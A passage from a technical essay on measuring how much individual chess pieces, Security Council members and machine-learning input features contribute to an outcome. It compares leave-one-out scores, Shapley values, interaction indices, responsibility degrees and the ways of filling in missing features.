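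The choice of scale matters too. Suppose White has those 103 points of material and no king, against a bare black king. Shannon's formula gives about −97 pawns, ignoring the small terms for mobility and weak pawns. Spinnato's conversion turns this into a winning probability of practically zero, as it does for every other board on which only White's king is missing. Shannon's convention therefore amounts to $c = 0$ on the probability scale. The king is then a veto player and, unlike on the pawn scale, is credited with a share of what the other pieces contribute.

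### Giving the kings whatever is left over

In the discussion of *The REAL value of chess pieces*, the post that presents the Lichess command for piece values, a player suggested a way to score kings without removing them. Add up the leave-one-out scores of all the other pieces, subtract the sum from the evaluation, and give half of the difference to each king. With $E$ for the evaluation in pawns, each king gets

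$$\kappa = \tfrac12\Bigl(E - \sum_i \mathrm{LOO}_i\Bigr)$$

This avoids $c$ altogether, but it would work only if leave-one-out scores divided up the evaluation, which they don't.

The rook and pawn example shows that the kings' scores can change even when the kings stay on the same squares. We measure from 0.5 so that an even position counts as zero, which makes $E = 0.4$. The leave-one-out scores are 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves nothing over, so the kings get zero. Now suppose the rook and pawn also help each other, adding another 0.1 when both are present. $E$ rises to 0.5, but removing either piece now loses the extra 0.1 too, so the scores become 0.4 and 0.2, and each king gets −0.05. If the two pieces instead partly duplicate each other's work, so that together they add 0.1 less, each king gets +0.05.

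This holds for any position. Any evaluation can be written as a sum of amounts $d_T$, one for each group of pieces $T$, where $d_T$ is what the group adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller groups within it. Removing one member loses the group's whole amount, so the leave-one-out scores count a pair twice and a trio three times. Two bare kings are worth zero pawns, and the single pieces cancel, which leaves

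$$\kappa = -\tfrac12 \sum_{|T| \ge 2} (|T| - 1)\, d_T$$

The remainder consists of interactions between the other pieces. Some of these may well involve a king, as when a queen and a bishop attack it together, but the formula doesn't separate them from interactions that have nothing to do with either king. If a king affects what a single piece is worth, as with the rook that had to stay at home, the effect cancels out. Both kings always get the same number, even if only one is in danger.

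Actual positions can produce very large remainders. One commenter on *The REAL value of chess pieces* looks at the position after 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Bc5 3.Qf3 Qg5 4.Qxf7+, where White's queen and the bishop protecting it each score about 20 pawns. Without the bishop, Black could capture the queen, so the two scores largely count the same loss. Another commenter found a white pawn worth 91.6. The extension's developer guessed that without it, Black could promote a pawn. Under the proposal, the white pawn alone would lower each king's score by 45.8 pawns.

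In the sample position that came with Stockfish's piece-value display, each king would get about −7.3. Shapley values wouldn't solve the problem, because fixed kings are present in every set of remaining pieces.

### A veto in the Security Council

We can sensibly measure veto power when rules cover what happens without the veto player. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, of which five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under the UN Charter article quoted in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2014), each member has one vote, and a non-procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, including those of all five permanent members.

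The value function is 1 if a coalition can pass a resolution by itself and 0 if it can't. A coalition without France is worth 0 because of the Charter, whereas the analyst had to invent the zero for the board without a king. Such coalitions also form in practice. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, reports a vote with eleven members in favour, two against and two abstaining. Eleven votes would otherwise have been enough, but Russia and China voted against the draft, so it failed.

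Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, proposed measuring voting power with the Shapley value. Because a resolution either passes or fails, a member's score is the probability of being pivotal, that is, of turning a losing coalition into a winning one when members join in a random order.

A non-permanent member is pivotal only by joining ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine non-permanent ones. The chance of being ninth is $\tfrac1{15}$. There are $\binom{14}{8} = 3{,}003$ possible sets of eight earlier members, and $\binom{9}{3} = 84$ of them have the right composition:

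$$\phi_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{15} \times \frac{84}{3003} \approx 0.0019$$

The scores of all fifteen members add up to 1, so each permanent member gets

$$\phi_{\text{permanent}} = \frac{1 - 10 \times 0.001865}{5} \approx 0.196$$

The formula for the king gives the same result. With $c = 0$, $\bar w_k$ is the probability that $k$ randomly chosen members, out of the other fourteen, could pass a resolution together with the permanent member in question. They must include the other four permanent members and at least four non-permanent ones, so

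$$\phi_{\text{permanent}} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{k=8}^{14} \frac{\binom{10}{k-4}}{\binom{14}{k}} \approx \frac{2.944}{15} \approx 0.196$$

A permanent member therefore has about 105 times the power of a non-permanent member, although each has one vote. Leave-one-out scores calculated from a unanimous Council would be much cruder, with 1 for every permanent member and 0 for everyone else.

The index also gives sensible results when the rules change. Until 1965 the Council had six non-permanent members and needed seven votes. According to Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, the reform reduced the permanent members' combined share of power from 98.7% to 98.14%. But ten non-permanent members now shared the rest, so each had less power than before, and the ratio of a permanent member's power to a non-permanent member's rose from about 91 to 105.

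The Council also has a counterpart to Shannon's 200 points. Felsenthal and Machover show that the written rule is equivalent to a weighted vote in which each permanent member has 7 votes, each other member has 1, and a resolution needs 39. With a suitable threshold, any permanent-member weight above 6, such as 100, would describe the same rule and leave every member's power unchanged. The 7 therefore doesn't measure a permanent member's power, just as the 200 doesn't measure the king's importance.

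Even with clear rules, a veto player's score depends on how the analyst summarises the coalitions. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, compares three power indices and warns that critics of a voting rule may prefer those that make power look concentrated, while its supporters may prefer the others. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given member. The UN Security Council has 848 winning coalitions, and a permanent member is decisive in all of them, while any other member is decisive in only 84. The Deegan–Packel index considers only winning coalitions in which every member is needed, which here have nine members, and divides the credit for each coalition equally among them.

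| Index | Permanent member | Other member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.196 | 0.0019 | 105 |
| Banzhaf | 0.167 | 0.0165 | 10 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.111 | 0.0444 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf, with abstention | 0.104 | 0.0481 | 2.2 |

The last row comes from Felsenthal and Machover and reflects how the Council votes in practice. The Charter appears to require a yes from every permanent member, but the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto since 1946, or its absence since 1950. An "absent" player in the Shapley–Shubik calculation is therefore a country that votes no, not one that stays away. Felsenthal and Machover account for abstention by letting permanent members vote yes, vote no or abstain with equal probability, an assumption they admit is debatable. This change alone reduces the Banzhaf ratio from 10 to about 2. Both versions are meaningful because the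 Charter's text or the Council's practice determines the outcome of every combination of votes.

Felsenthal and Machover also calculate each member's blocking power, the probability that it could have defeated a resolution that passed. For a permanent member this is 1 whether or not abstention counts as a veto. The king's blocking power would also be 1, but it would be 1 in every position, so it couldn't help explain why one position is better than another.

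## Threats, guards and duplicate defenders

Ordinary pieces can also matter because of what they prevent, and removing them often reveals this. In the queen sacrifice on h7 from Puri and colleagues, SARFA highlights the white bishop that guards g6, although the bishop never moves. With the bishop removed, the engine searches the new position from scratch and finds that the black king can escape to g6. The sacrifice then looks much worse than White's other moves, so the bishop gets a high score.

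In another of their examples, a threat decides the game without Black having to carry it out. Black's queen and light-squared bishop threaten mate on g2, which White's queen on d2 prevents. Black sacrifices a rook on d4. If White recaptures with the pawn on c3, Black's other bishop goes to b4 and attacks both the queen and an undefended rook on a5. White's queen can't deal with this properly because it has to keep guarding g2. Without the light-squared bishop, the queen would be free to leave, and the sacrifice would be much less effective. An engine that searches can therefore credit the bishop for the threatened mate even though it is never played.

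This depends on the search. A material count subtracts 3 points for a missing bishop, whether or not it was guarding anything. Modern static evaluations do better. Stockfish's threat inputs help it identify which pieces are under threat, but they cover only attacks on occupied squares, and g6 is empty. The network may have learned from the positions of the bishop and king that such a guard is valuable, but this isn't guaranteed.

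SARFA can't highlight g6 itself either, because the square has no piece to remove. Puri and colleagues list this among the method's limitations and suggest adding pieces to the board to measure the importance of empty squares.

### Two guards and two attackers

A search doesn't help if two pieces do the same job. Suppose White threatens mate, and Black has two pieces, A and B, that can each prevent it alone. The value is 1 if Black survives and 0 if White gives mate.

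By contrast, some attacks need two pieces. Black's queen can give mate by capturing a pawn next to the white king, but only if a bishop protects the queen. Without the bishop, the king takes the queen, and without the queen there is no attack. The value is 1 if the mate works and 0 if it doesn't.

| Pieces present | Either guard suffices | Attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
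| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each guard has a leave-one-out score of $1 - 1 = 0$, although Black gets mated if both are gone. For the Shapley value, the guard that is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each averages $\tfrac12$. The attack has the same values as the two-feature product model, so each attacker has a leave-one-out score of 1 and a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$.

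The Shapley values are the same, but they call for opposite decisions. Black can safely exchange one of the guards, whereas exchanging one of the attackers ends the attack. The interaction term, used earlier for the king and another piece, distinguishes the two cases. When A and B are the only pieces in question, it is

$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the guards this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for the attackers it is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$. A negative term means that the pieces duplicate each other's work, and a positive one means that they need each other. If the term is zero, each piece adds the same amount with or without the other. Including a piece that does nothing shows what the other scores confuse:

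| Score | Each guard | Each attacker | Idle piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Interaction with the other piece | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives a duplicate guard the same score as an idle piece, and the Shapley value gives it the same score as an attacker. When there are only two pieces, a simple formula connects all three quantities:

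$$\phi_A = \mathrm{LOO}_A - \tfrac12 I_{AB}$$

The sign of the interaction depends on whether the evaluation measures White's chances or Black's. If we score Black's guards by White's chance of winning, the value is 1 with neither guard and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is $0 - 0 - 0 + 1 = +1$. An analyst who evaluates from White's side, as Spinnato does, has to reverse the sign for a pair of black pieces before reading it as duplication or dependence.

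*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same two patterns among neural network components and calls them OR gates and AND gates.

### A threat that a guard already stops

Suppose that White has one attacker and Black has one guard that stops it. If we measure White's success, the attacker alone is worth 1, and every other combination is worth 0. With both on the board, removing the guard lets the attack through, so the guard's leave-one-out score is −1. Removing the attacker changes nothing, so its score is 0. The Shapley values are $-\tfrac12$ for the guard and $+\tfrac12$ for the attacker.

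This is the basic form of a threat that nobody carries out, and leave-one-out gives no credit to the piece making it. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else the guard could be doing. If the guard would have stayed on its square anyway, the threat does Black no harm. If Black badly needs it elsewhere, as White needed the queen in the example with the mate on g2, a search run without the attacker will find the better use for the guard, and the attacker will get a score above zero. In practice, then, removal measures a standing threat by how much the opponent loses by having to keep guarding against it.

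### More than two pieces

On a real board, the interaction between two pieces may depend on which others are present. The Shapley interaction index, the weighted average used earlier for the king's interactions, allows for this. But as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, the index no longer satisfies efficiency once it includes interactions. For example, the two guards' Shapley values add up to 1, but adding their interaction of −1 brings the total to 0.

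*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes a different index, whose values do sum to the total. When it covers single pieces and pairs, each piece gets only what it adds to an empty coalition, and the pairs account for the rest. The guards then get 1 each and their pair gets −1, while the attackers get 0 each and their pair gets +1, so both totals are 1. These values are also easier to interpret, since they show that each guard is sufficient alone and that neither attacker is.

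Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose Black has three pieces and needs any two of them to prevent mate. If the third piece is absent, the other two are both needed, and their interaction is +1. If it is present, either of the other two is enough, and their interaction is −1. The Shapley interaction index weights these cases equally and gives 0. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) describes the general problem using a function that is 1 when at least half of its inputs are present. The Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair of inputs, although they clearly interact. In the chess example, the index by Dhamdhere and colleagues gives each pair $+\tfrac13$, a value that suggests dependence but does not show the duplication.

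For a player who wants to know about the position on the board, it may be better not to average. The analyst can evaluate the full board, the board without A, the board without B, and the board without either:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{A\}) - v(N \setminus \{B\}) + v(N \setminus \{A,B\})$$

With the three pieces above, the formula gives −1 for every pair, which is correct for the actual position because Black can spare any one of the pieces but no two. It also needs few evaluations. At the start of a game, the 30 pieces besides the kings form 435 pairs, so 466 evaluations cover the full board, every single removal and every pair. Evaluating all coalitions of those pieces would take more than a billion. However, removing pairs can't detect three guards when any one of them is enough, because the third still prevents mate after two are gone and the formula gives zero.

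### Degree of responsibility

The theory of causation has another way to deal with duplicates. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that an outcome may not depend on a part as things stand, but may come to depend on it after some other changes. If $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed, the part's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A part that is not a cause of the outcome gets 0. The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is $\tfrac16$. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those six voters gets 1.

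In the example with two guards, removing either guard makes Black's survival depend on the other, so one change is enough ($k = 1$) and each guard gets $\tfrac12$. The mate already depends on each attacker, so no change is needed ($k = 0$) and each attacker gets 1. The degree of responsibility therefore separates the two cases, unlike the Shapley value, and gives the guards some credit, unlike leave-one-out.

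| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two guards, either suffices | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three guards, any one suffices | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three guards, any two suffice | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Two attackers, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three attackers, all needed | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. In their example, a degree of $\tfrac13$ means that a system can survive the failure of any two of the components in question. A chess player could likewise use the degree to work out how many guards the defence can lose before the next loss is fatal.

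Duplicates can differ in responsibility when only one of them produces the outcome. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a simple model, where the bottle breaks if either child throws, each has responsibility $\tfrac12$. In a more detailed model, which records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy has responsibility 1 and Billy 0. If a black piece actually captured an attacker that another could have captured, the same reasoning would give more responsibility to the piece that made the capture. If White never carries out the threat, neither guard captures anything, so this reasoning can't distinguish between them.

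The measure applies only to outcomes that either happen or don't, such as "Black avoids mate." To use an engine evaluation, the analyst must first choose a threshold, such as a 50% winning probability, and the scores may depend on that choice.

It also ignores how many ways a part can become decisive, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) notes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three get $\tfrac12$, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. In a chess version, a queen might be able to prevent mate alone, while a knight and a pawn can prevent it together. Each piece becomes decisive after one removal, so each gets $\tfrac12$. The Shapley values are $\tfrac23$ for the queen and $\tfrac16$ for each of the others, which seems to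 describe the defence better.

### Scores near 100 and scores below zero

Leave-one-out can also make a piece look far too important. In *The REAL value of chess pieces*, the developer of the Lichess command, which searches to a depth of ten moves by each side, applies it to a puzzle. Several of Black's pieces get very high values, and the developer explains that values approach 100 pawns when mate would be unavoidable without the piece. Black's position is collapsing and every one of those pieces is essential to holding it together, so the high values don't mean that Black is doing well. As with the attack that needs both pieces, if a defence needs three pieces, leave-one-out attributes the loss of the whole game to each of them.

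The size of these scores comes mostly from the scale. Under the conversion Spinnato uses, a defender whose removal allows mate in an even position scores 0.5, because the chance of winning falls from 50% to practically zero. A piece whose removal worsens the same position by three pawns scores about 0.25. The defender's score is therefore about twice as large on this scale, but more than thirty times as large when measured in pawns. If the defender's side is already five pawns behind, its chance of winning is only about 14%, so the defender can't score more than 0.14 even if removing it allows mate. Converting to probabilities can therefore make vital defenders hard to notice in a bad position, although measuring in pawns exaggerates their importance.

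Pieces can also score zero for different reasons. In the developer's examples, an h-pawn in a popular opening scores zero because it makes no difference to the evaluation at that point, and a black rook in the puzzle scores zero because Black will lose it in every reasonable line. A duplicate guard would also score zero, even though it may be doing something essential, because another piece could take over.

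A pawn in the same puzzle position as the doomed rook has a negative score. The evaluation is +10 with the pawn, and the game would be a draw without it, so the pawn hurts its own side. The post doesn't explain how, though the pawn may be taking away a square that its king needs. The cause is clearer in Spinnato's example, where the white pawn on f4 blocks White's own rook.

A negative score is accurate as a comparison between the board with the piece and the board without it, and it can help a player notice a piece that is in the way. But it doesn't mean the player should get rid of the piece. A player can't lift a pawn off the board, and moving it or giving it away takes a turn, which may let the opponent do more harm than the pawn was doing.

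### Passing the turn

Chess players can look for threats more directly by leaving every piece where it is and asking what the opponent would do with the next turn. Programmers call passing the turn like this a null move, although the rules of chess don't allow it.

The null move is established practice. ChessBase's *Fritz 20 Handbook* describes a Threat command that uses a red arrow to show what the opponent could do if the player made no defensive move. ChessBase's *Show Threat* recommends such features for training. It describes a game against a beginner who was usually at a loss for a move but found a defence almost instantly once the author explained what the previous move was for.

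Passing can also give a threat a size. Let $p_{\text{move}}$ be the winning chance of the player whose turn it is, and $p_{\text{pass}}$ the same player's chance after passing. Then

$$\tau = p_{\text{move}} - p_{\text{pass}}$$

If a player has a 60% chance of winning but would have only 10% after passing, the threat is worth 0.5. Even in a quiet position, the value is usually small but positive, because an extra move is generally useful.

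This doesn't identify the pieces behind the threat, but a combination with removal might. As a proposal, the analyst could remove an opposing piece $i$, calculate $\tau$ again, and take the difference:

$$\tau_i = \tau(N) - \tau(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A piece that takes no part in the threat should change both winning chances by similar amounts, so most of its effect would cancel. A piece that makes the threat possible would get a high score. Removing $i$ could still produce illegal boards, as with any method that removes pieces.

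A pass reveals only threats that still need an answer. In the example with the mate on g2, if White passed before the rook sacrifice, the queen would still guard g2, so Black would have no mate there. To find a threat that a guard already stops, the analyst must first remove or disable the guard, or both guards if there are two. Passing is also impossible in check, because the opponent could then capture the king.

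Another failure occurs in zugzwang, where any move makes a player's position worse. One example has a white king on f5 and pawn on e4 against a black king on d4 and pawn on e5. Whoever has to move must stop protecting their pawn, and loses. If it is White's turn, White's chance of winning is 0, but after a pass it would be 1, so $\tau = -1$. A threat display would draw an arrow for Black's best move even though every black move loses.

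Zugzwang is a serious problem for engines, which use null moves to save time. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) describes the standard method, in which the program passes and then searches the resulting position less deeply than usual. If the position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed it, the program skips the full search, on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good as passing. This assumption is false in zugzwang, so programs avoid null moves in endgames where zugzwang is common. The failure is less serious when null moves are used for explanation, because the analyst can see from a clearly negative $\tau$ that the trouble lies in the obligation to move.

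The shallower search can also overlook threats. David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested their program on 434 positions with a mate in four. It solved 433 when it shortened the null-move search by one half-move (a move by one side), 385 when it shortened it by two, and 379 by three. To remedy this, they had the program continue the search at slightly reduced depth instead of stopping at once, and return to the original depth if the result revealed zugzwang. With this change and a three-half-move reduction, the program solved 431. A program that explains a single position has much less need to save time, so it can search at full depth after the pass.

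### Disabling an ability

A more targeted method is to leave a piece on its square but forbid it to capture. Since a check is a threat to capture the king, the piece couldn't give check either, and the enemy king could step onto squares the piece had guarded. The piece could still block lines, make non-capturing moves and be captured. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar technique for neural networks, called path patching, which changes one component's effect on a single later component and leaves its other effects alone. This report only proposes the chess version.

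Write $N_i^*$ for the full board with piece $i$ disabled. The leave-one-out score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = \bigl[v(N) - v(N_i^*)\bigr] + \bigl[v(N_i^*) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

The first bracket measures what the piece contributes by being able to capture, and the second measures everything else its presence contributes. Suppose the value is 1 if the queen sacrifice on h7 leads to mate and 0 if it doesn't. The black king can escape to g6 whether the bishop is disabled or removed, so the bishop's whole score of 1 belongs in the first bracket. Nearly all of the negative score for Spinnato's pawn on f4 would probably fall in the second bracket, because a disabled pawn would still block the rook.

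This would even give the king a score without removing it from the board. In Spinnato's example, White has about a 98% chance of winning with a king and rook against a bare king. If the white king could no longer guard squares, the game would be a draw, so that ability would be worth about 0.48, as much as the whole rook. But the analyst would need an extra rule, because the two kings could then stand next to each other, which never happens in chess.

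Disabling one of two duplicate guards changes nothing, so the analyst still has to test them together. Evaluation is a bigger problem, because the engine's network learned from games in which every piece could capture. A programmer could change the rules the search follows, but the network would still value a disabled rook as a normal one. The results should be reliable when the search reaches mate or a certain draw, and much less so when it stops earlier and relies on the network. The analyst must also decide how long the ban on capturing lasts. A one-move ban tests whether the piece is needed against an immediate threat, while a permanent ban also prevents any captures the piece might have made later.

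## What should stand in for a missing part

An empty square can't stand in for a king, and most machine-learning inputs have a milder form of this problem. A loan model, for instance, may have no value that means "income unknown". Covert and colleagues describe fourteen ways to remove a feature from a model, and four are enough to show what happens to a constraining element.

### Four kinds of stand-in

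The simplest stand-in is a fixed baseline, with $v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$ as before. The scores then correctly compare the actual case with one other case, but they depend on which case the analyst picks. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product model, where each feature had a Shapley value of $\tfrac12$ with zeros as the baseline. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, only the second feature differs from the actual case, so the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 1.

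In marginal removal, the analyst copies the absent features from a randomly chosen case in the data and averages the output over many such draws:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a random case and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The draws do not depend on the features that are still present, so the average shows how the output would respond if somebody set those features to their actual values and left the others to chance.

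Conditional removal averages only over cases that agree with the features still present:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

This is the output that a person who knew only those features should expect.

Uniform removal gives every allowed value of an absent feature the same probability, however rare that value is in practice. With $U$ for such a draw,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, U_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

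This tests the model over its whole range, including combinations that nobody would ever meet.

Suppose a model predicts a fire (1) if there is both oxygen and a spark, and no fire (0) otherwise. This is the product model again. Every record in the data has oxygen, and one in ten has a spark. For a case with both, the Shapley values are:

| Stand-in | Oxygen | Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
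| Baseline with oxygen but no spark | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal draws | 0 | 0.9 |
| Conditional draws | 0 | 0.9 |
| Uniform draws (present or absent, 50% each) | 0.375 | 0.375 |

In the marginal row, the average output over the data is 0.1. Fixing the oxygen leaves it at 0.1, because oxygen is always present in the data, while fixing the spark raises it to 1.

The presence of White's king behaves like the oxygen. If the baseline is an empty square, the king's score depends on $c$, the value the analyst has to invent for a board without a white king. If the stand-in is drawn uniformly from "present" and "absent", half of the boards have no white king, so $c$ affects the score half as strongly. If the stand-ins come from real games, the king is always present, so its score is zero.

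Drawing replacements for missing pieces usually works better for guards. In the queen sacrifice on h7, a white bishop guards the escape square g6. Most other games have no bishop guarding that square, so marginal draws would usually open it and credit the bishop with closing it. Conditional draws would do the same unless the other pieces revealed where the bishop was. Uniform draws would also remove the guard, but they would place the other absent pieces at random too, and most of the resulting boards would not resemble real games.

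### Why a constant part scores zero

Suppose that feature $i$ has the same value $x_i$ in the case to be explained and throughout the reference distribution. Take any coalition $S$ that doesn't include $i$, and let $R$ be all the other absent features. Under marginal removal,

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_i, X_R)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, x_i, X_R)\bigr] = v(S \cup \{i\})$$

The middle step replaces $X_i$ with $x_i$, which changes nothing because the two are always equal. Under conditional removal, every case that matches $x_S$ also has the value $x_i$, so requiring a match on $x_i$ as well excludes no cases:

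$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S,\, X_i = x_i\bigr] = v(S \cup \{i\})$$

A fixed baseline is a reference distribution with a single case, so the proof covers any feature that equals its baseline value. The proof also covers uniform draws if the analyst takes the range of allowed values from the data, because the range of a constant feature is then a single point.

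Feature $i$ therefore adds nothing to any coalition. Its leave-one-out score, its Shapley value and its interaction with every other feature are all zero. The proof doesn't depend on what the model does with the feature, so the score would be zero even if removing the feature reduced the output to nothing or crashed the program.

For a single baseline, this result is a deliberate requirement. Sarpong and Commey list it as the "missingness" axiom, one of three from which the inventors of SHAP derived the Shapley value.

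A part that is nearly constant in the data scores nearly zero. If a fraction $q$ of the records lacked oxygen, independently of whether there was a spark, oxygen's Shapley value with marginal draws would be $0.55q$. If one record in a hundred lacked oxygen, it would score 0.0055, even though every fire in the data needed it.

Features that vary can also score zero. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight $\beta_i$ and adds up the results:

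$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. A loan applicant with exactly the average income gets a score of zero for income, however much weight the model puts on it. This problem is easier to notice than it is with a constant feature, because applicants with other incomes get other scores, while a constant feature scores zero in every case.

LIME, another widely used method, has a version for tables of data that, according to Covert and colleagues, replaces a discrete feature only with values that differ from the actual one. This seems to avoid the problem unless the data contain no other value. The analyst then has to invent one, as with the kingless board.

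### Causes and background conditions

Philosophers who write about causation distinguish causes from background conditions. After a house fire, an investigator reports the faulty wire and doesn't mention the oxygen, though the house couldn't have burned without it. The wire is what distinguishes this house from similar houses that didn't burn. Fire also needs oxygen in a factory that normally keeps it out, but there the investigator might well name the leak that let it in, because the comparison is with the factory's normal, oxygen-free state.

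Marginal scores depend on the records used to fill in for a missing part. If nine in ten records came from times when the factory had no oxygen, the oxygen and the spark would each score 0.495.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that we can ask how far an input is responsible for an output only after specifying what the input should have been instead. They compare each case with the average over the data and say that a value equal to its average contributes nothing to the deviation from that average. On this view, the king's presence should score zero. Every chess position has two kings, so their presence can't explain why White is winning in one position and losing in another.

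The zero is wrong if the question is instead what the model's output depends on. Under the null-player axiom, a feature the model doesn't use also scores zero, so the scores alone can't distinguish an irrelevant input from a condition that every case meets. Suppose a bank's model rejects anyone under 18, but all the applicants in the data are adults. The input "is an adult" then scores zero. An auditor who concluded that the model had no age check would be wrong, and a developer who deleted the input as useless would remove the check.

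The bank can test this by running the model on an application from a 17-year-old, because it knows what the right answer would be. Nobody can run the same test on the king's presence, but it is possible for the king's square, which varies from game to game. In Khismatullin–Eljanov, the best move was to move the king from f1 to g1, and that is compatible with a score of zero for the king's presence.

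### Inputs that could not occur

Marginal removal takes replacement values from real data, but it can combine them in impossible ways. Suppose we treat each square of the chessboard as a feature and explain a position with White's king on e1. If we keep e1 and copy the other squares from a game in which White has castled to g1, the board has two white kings. If we keep the empty g1 and copy e1 from the castled game, White has no king. The king's square would get a nonzero score, but partly because of illegal boards.

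The same happens with ordinary data. Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) describes a model whose inputs include a person's age and whether the person has a driving licence. Marginal draws can produce a licence holder too young to drive. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with inputs $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. Replacing $X_3$ alone almost always violates the equation. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may have little to do with its behaviour on real cases.

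Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a program that identified the outliers perfectly, then used Shapley values to explain why it flagged them. They counted an explanation as wrong unless the first five features had the five highest scores.

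With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was hardly any noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal had a far lower error rate throughout. Marginal removal did worse because it created the kind of anomalies it was supposed to explain. If the present features are readings of 1 and the random case contains readings of 0, the combination looks like an outlier even if both cases were normal. The comparison favours conditional removal in one respect, because Frye and colleagues knew the formula that generated the data and could draw from the exact conditional distribution. With real data, they would have had to estimate it.

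Off-distribution inputs can also hide what a model is doing. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than \$50,000, and then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar.

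This is possible because other features can reveal a person's sex. If $x_1$ is sex and some function $\Psi$ recovers it from the other features, a programmer can replace the model $f$ with

$$\tilde f(x_2, \dots, x_n) = f\bigl(\Psi(x_2, \dots, x_n),\, x_2, \dots, x_n\bigr)$$

The new model has no input for sex but makes the same decision about every real person as before. Sex therefore gets a marginal score of zero. That score correctly describes the formula, but it is misleading about the model's decisions.

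### Parts that can be inferred from the rest

Conditional removal avoids impossible combinations, but it has a weakness of its own. Janzing and colleagues show it with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. In their data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 in half of the cases. At the input $(1, 1)$, the coalitions have these values:

| Present features | Marginal | Conditional |
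|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With marginal draws, feature 1 scores 0.5 and feature 2 scores 0. With conditional draws, each scores 0.25, because knowing feature 2 is enough to know feature 1. The conditional scores follow the same pattern as those of the two guards who can each prevent mate alone, and leave-one-out again gives both features zero, including the only one the model uses.

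Features that are only partly predictable lose part of their credit. Rozenfeld works this out for a linear model with two features that have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

If the model ignores feature 1, then $\beta_1 = 0$, but the feature still gets a score of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. The scores must add up to the same total, so this amount is subtracted from feature 2's score.

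In chess, the effect is strongest for the king. In the square-by-square version, if only the white king's square is hidden, the other 63 squares contain no white king, so it must be on the hidden one. Conditional removal therefore puts it back, and its leave-one-out score is always zero, wherever it stands. With more squares hidden, the king's location becomes less certain, but a rook on f1 and unmoved pawns on f2, g2 and h2 would still suggest a castled king on g1. A king in its usual shelter would therefore tend to get less credit than an exposed one, even if both mattered equally to the engine.

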